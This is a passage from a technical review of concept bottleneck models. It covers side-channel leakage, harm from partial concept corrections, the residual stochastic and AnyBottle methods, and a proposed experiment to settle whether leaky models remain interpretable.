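where $\mathcal{R}_S$ is the loss with the concepts in $S$ corrected and $\mathcal{R}_{\varnothing}$ is the loss with none corrected. They prove that localisation can hold exactly, and sufficiency as closely as anyone likes, while the harm exceeds any chosen number. The proof uses a constructed example with squared error, which has no upper limit, so it shows that the two conditions can't guarantee safety but not how often they fail.

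Correcting a concept can turn a right answer into a wrong one if the side channel stays fixed. In a simplified case, suppose the side channel contains 0 if the bird belongs to the species that the predicted wing colour suggests, and 1 if it belongs to the other species. The model mistakes a black wing for a white one, but the side channel contains 1, so the label predictor correctly chooses the other species. When a person corrects the wing colour to black, the side channel still contains 1, so the label predictor switches to the wrong species.

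Espinosa Zarlenga's extra loss term discourages this when someone corrects every concept, but people usually correct only a few. Verghese and colleagues found that the term reduced harm after full correction but didn't reliably prevent it after partial correction, especially with incomplete lists. They add a second term that penalises the model whenever correcting one more concept raises the loss. The goal is

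$$\mathcal{R}_{S \cup \{i\}} \le \mathcal{R}_S$$

for every set $S$ and every further concept $i$. They report that the two terms together substantially reduce how often partial corrections do harm, and how much, without lowering concept or task performance. Checking every set soon becomes impossible. Seven groups of bird concepts have 128 possible sets of corrections, but 28 groups have about 268 million, so a practitioner would have to test a sample, starting with the few concepts that users are most likely to correct.

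Marcou, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2026), in *Residual Stochastic Concept Bottleneck Models*, change the side channel instead. Their model learns how the concepts and the unlabelled values vary together, using a multivariate normal distribution over their logits. When someone corrects a concept, the model updates the side channel to match. For one concept and one unlabelled value, the updated mean is

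$$\mu_r' = \mu_r + \frac{\sigma_{rc}}{\sigma_c^2}\,\big(z_c^{\text{new}} - \mu_c\big),$$

where $\mu_c$ and $\mu_r$ are the predicted means, $\sigma_c^2$ is the concept's variance, and $\sigma_{rc}$ is the covariance between the two. If the variance is 1, the covariance is 0.5, and a correction raises the concept's logit from −1 to 2, the unlabelled value rises by 1.5. If the covariance is zero, it doesn't move.

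Marcou and colleagues tested the design on CUB and AwA2, using both the full concept lists and lists shortened to 22 concepts for CUB and 9 for AwA2. They report that on the shortened lists it performed the task better than competing concept models, and that corrections were still effective. But the update relies on correlations in the training data. If striped wings usually go with yellow legs, correcting "striped wing" will push the side channel towards yellow legs even for a bird whose legs are brown.

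### Finding the missing concepts

Both sides would prefer a longer list if someone could supply the right concepts. Stammer, Rao and colleagues (2026), in *AnyBottle*, automate the search. They start with a sparse autoencoder, a network that re-expresses another network's activations using a large dictionary of features, of which only a few are active at a time. These features are candidate concepts without names. An ordinary classifier, the "teacher", uses the same activations and shows what accuracy is possible. The method then adds concepts one at a time:

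1. Fit the teacher's outputs as closely as possible using the concepts chosen so far. The part that remains unexplained is the residual $R$.
2. Take the examples with the largest residuals and find the parts of each input that influence the teacher but not the current concept model.
3. Make a shortlist of features that are active in those parts.
4. Score each feature on the shortlist by how well its activations across all examples, $c_j$, match the residual, and add the best one:
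$$s_j = \frac{\lVert c_j^\top R \rVert_2}{\lVert c_j \rVert_2}.$$
5. Retrain the concept model and repeat until it is close enough to the teacher or stops improving.

On a set of ten everyday object classes, the 11th round added a feature for toothed chains, which helped with chainsaws, and the 15th added one for small spheres, which helped with golf balls. Across six image datasets, the final lists averaged 145 concepts, and balanced accuracy averaged 0.4 percentage points below the teacher's. With random selection, the lists averaged 231 concepts and the gap was 2.1 points.

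The number of concepts needed varied widely. On three of the datasets, 27 or fewer were enough to reach 90% of the model's final accuracy. On skin lesions, reaching 90% took 135 concepts, and reaching 98% took more than twice as many. On a collection of news articles, about 94 concepts gave 90.4% accuracy, the same as a linear classifier using 31,477 features.

The method finds whatever the teacher relies on, including its shortcuts. If the teacher identifies malignant lesions by the ruler beside them, a feature for rulers will reduce the residual and be added to the list. Stammer and colleagues argue that a short list makes such features easier for a person to notice. This is plausible, but someone still has to check the list. The method also can't find a concept that is missing from the autoencoder's dictionary.

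Discovered concepts also lack reliable meanings at first. For the text datasets, one language model described each concept from its most active examples, and another used the description to predict the concept's activation on new text. The average correlation between predicted and actual activation was 0.47 for news and 0.53 for medical abstracts, so the descriptions captured only part of what activates the concepts. Before a discovered concept's accuracy can be tracked during training, people therefore have to agree on what its name means and label held-out examples.

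AnyBottle builds its concept list from scratch, but a practitioner could start the first round with an existing human-written list, so that the method adds only concepts missing from it. Stammer and colleagues didn't test this. For someone with accurate curves for 22 concepts and an unexplained gap in task accuracy, this approach would narrow thousands of candidates to a few worth labelling.

### What would settle the dispute

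Both sides accept that leakage is common when concept lists are short and that a strict bottleneck can reduce accuracy. Both judge models by what happens when someone corrects the concepts, which Parisini and colleagues call the only robust indicator of interpretability in a bottleneck model. They disagree about whether a model that passes this test is interpretable enough when part of its evidence remains hidden. Espinosa Zarlenga thinks it can be, while Parisini and colleagues think concept embeddings can pass the test for the wrong reasons.

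Existing results are inconclusive because most of them come from test data that resemble the training data, where a shortcut in the side channel looks like useful information. Koh and colleagues changed the backgrounds of their bird photographs and found that their joint and independent models made the same number of errors. But their list included all 112 concepts, so other information would have helped the joint model less.

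A better experiment would leave out a concept that the task needs, such as leg colour, and add a shortcut, such as a background paired with each species in training. The researchers would keep labels for both but withhold them from the models. They would train a strict model, and a leaky one with both extra loss terms, on lists of 112, 56 and 22 concepts. They would then shuffle the backgrounds in the test photographs and correct the listed concepts a few at a time.

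If the leaky model stayed more accurate than the strict model at every stage, it would have learned leg colour or something equally useful, and Espinosa Zarlenga's position would be much stronger. If it became less accurate, or if corrections stopped helping, the hidden information would be mostly the shortcut.

To test the objection that the explanations mislead, the researchers would need, besides measuring accuracy, to show people the predicted concepts for each photograph and ask whether the model's answer is likely to be right. If people caught the strict model's mistakes but trusted the leaky model's wrong answers, the strict bottleneck would have an advantage that correction tests can't measure. If they judged both models equally well, it would be hard to justify giving up the leaky model's extra accuracy.
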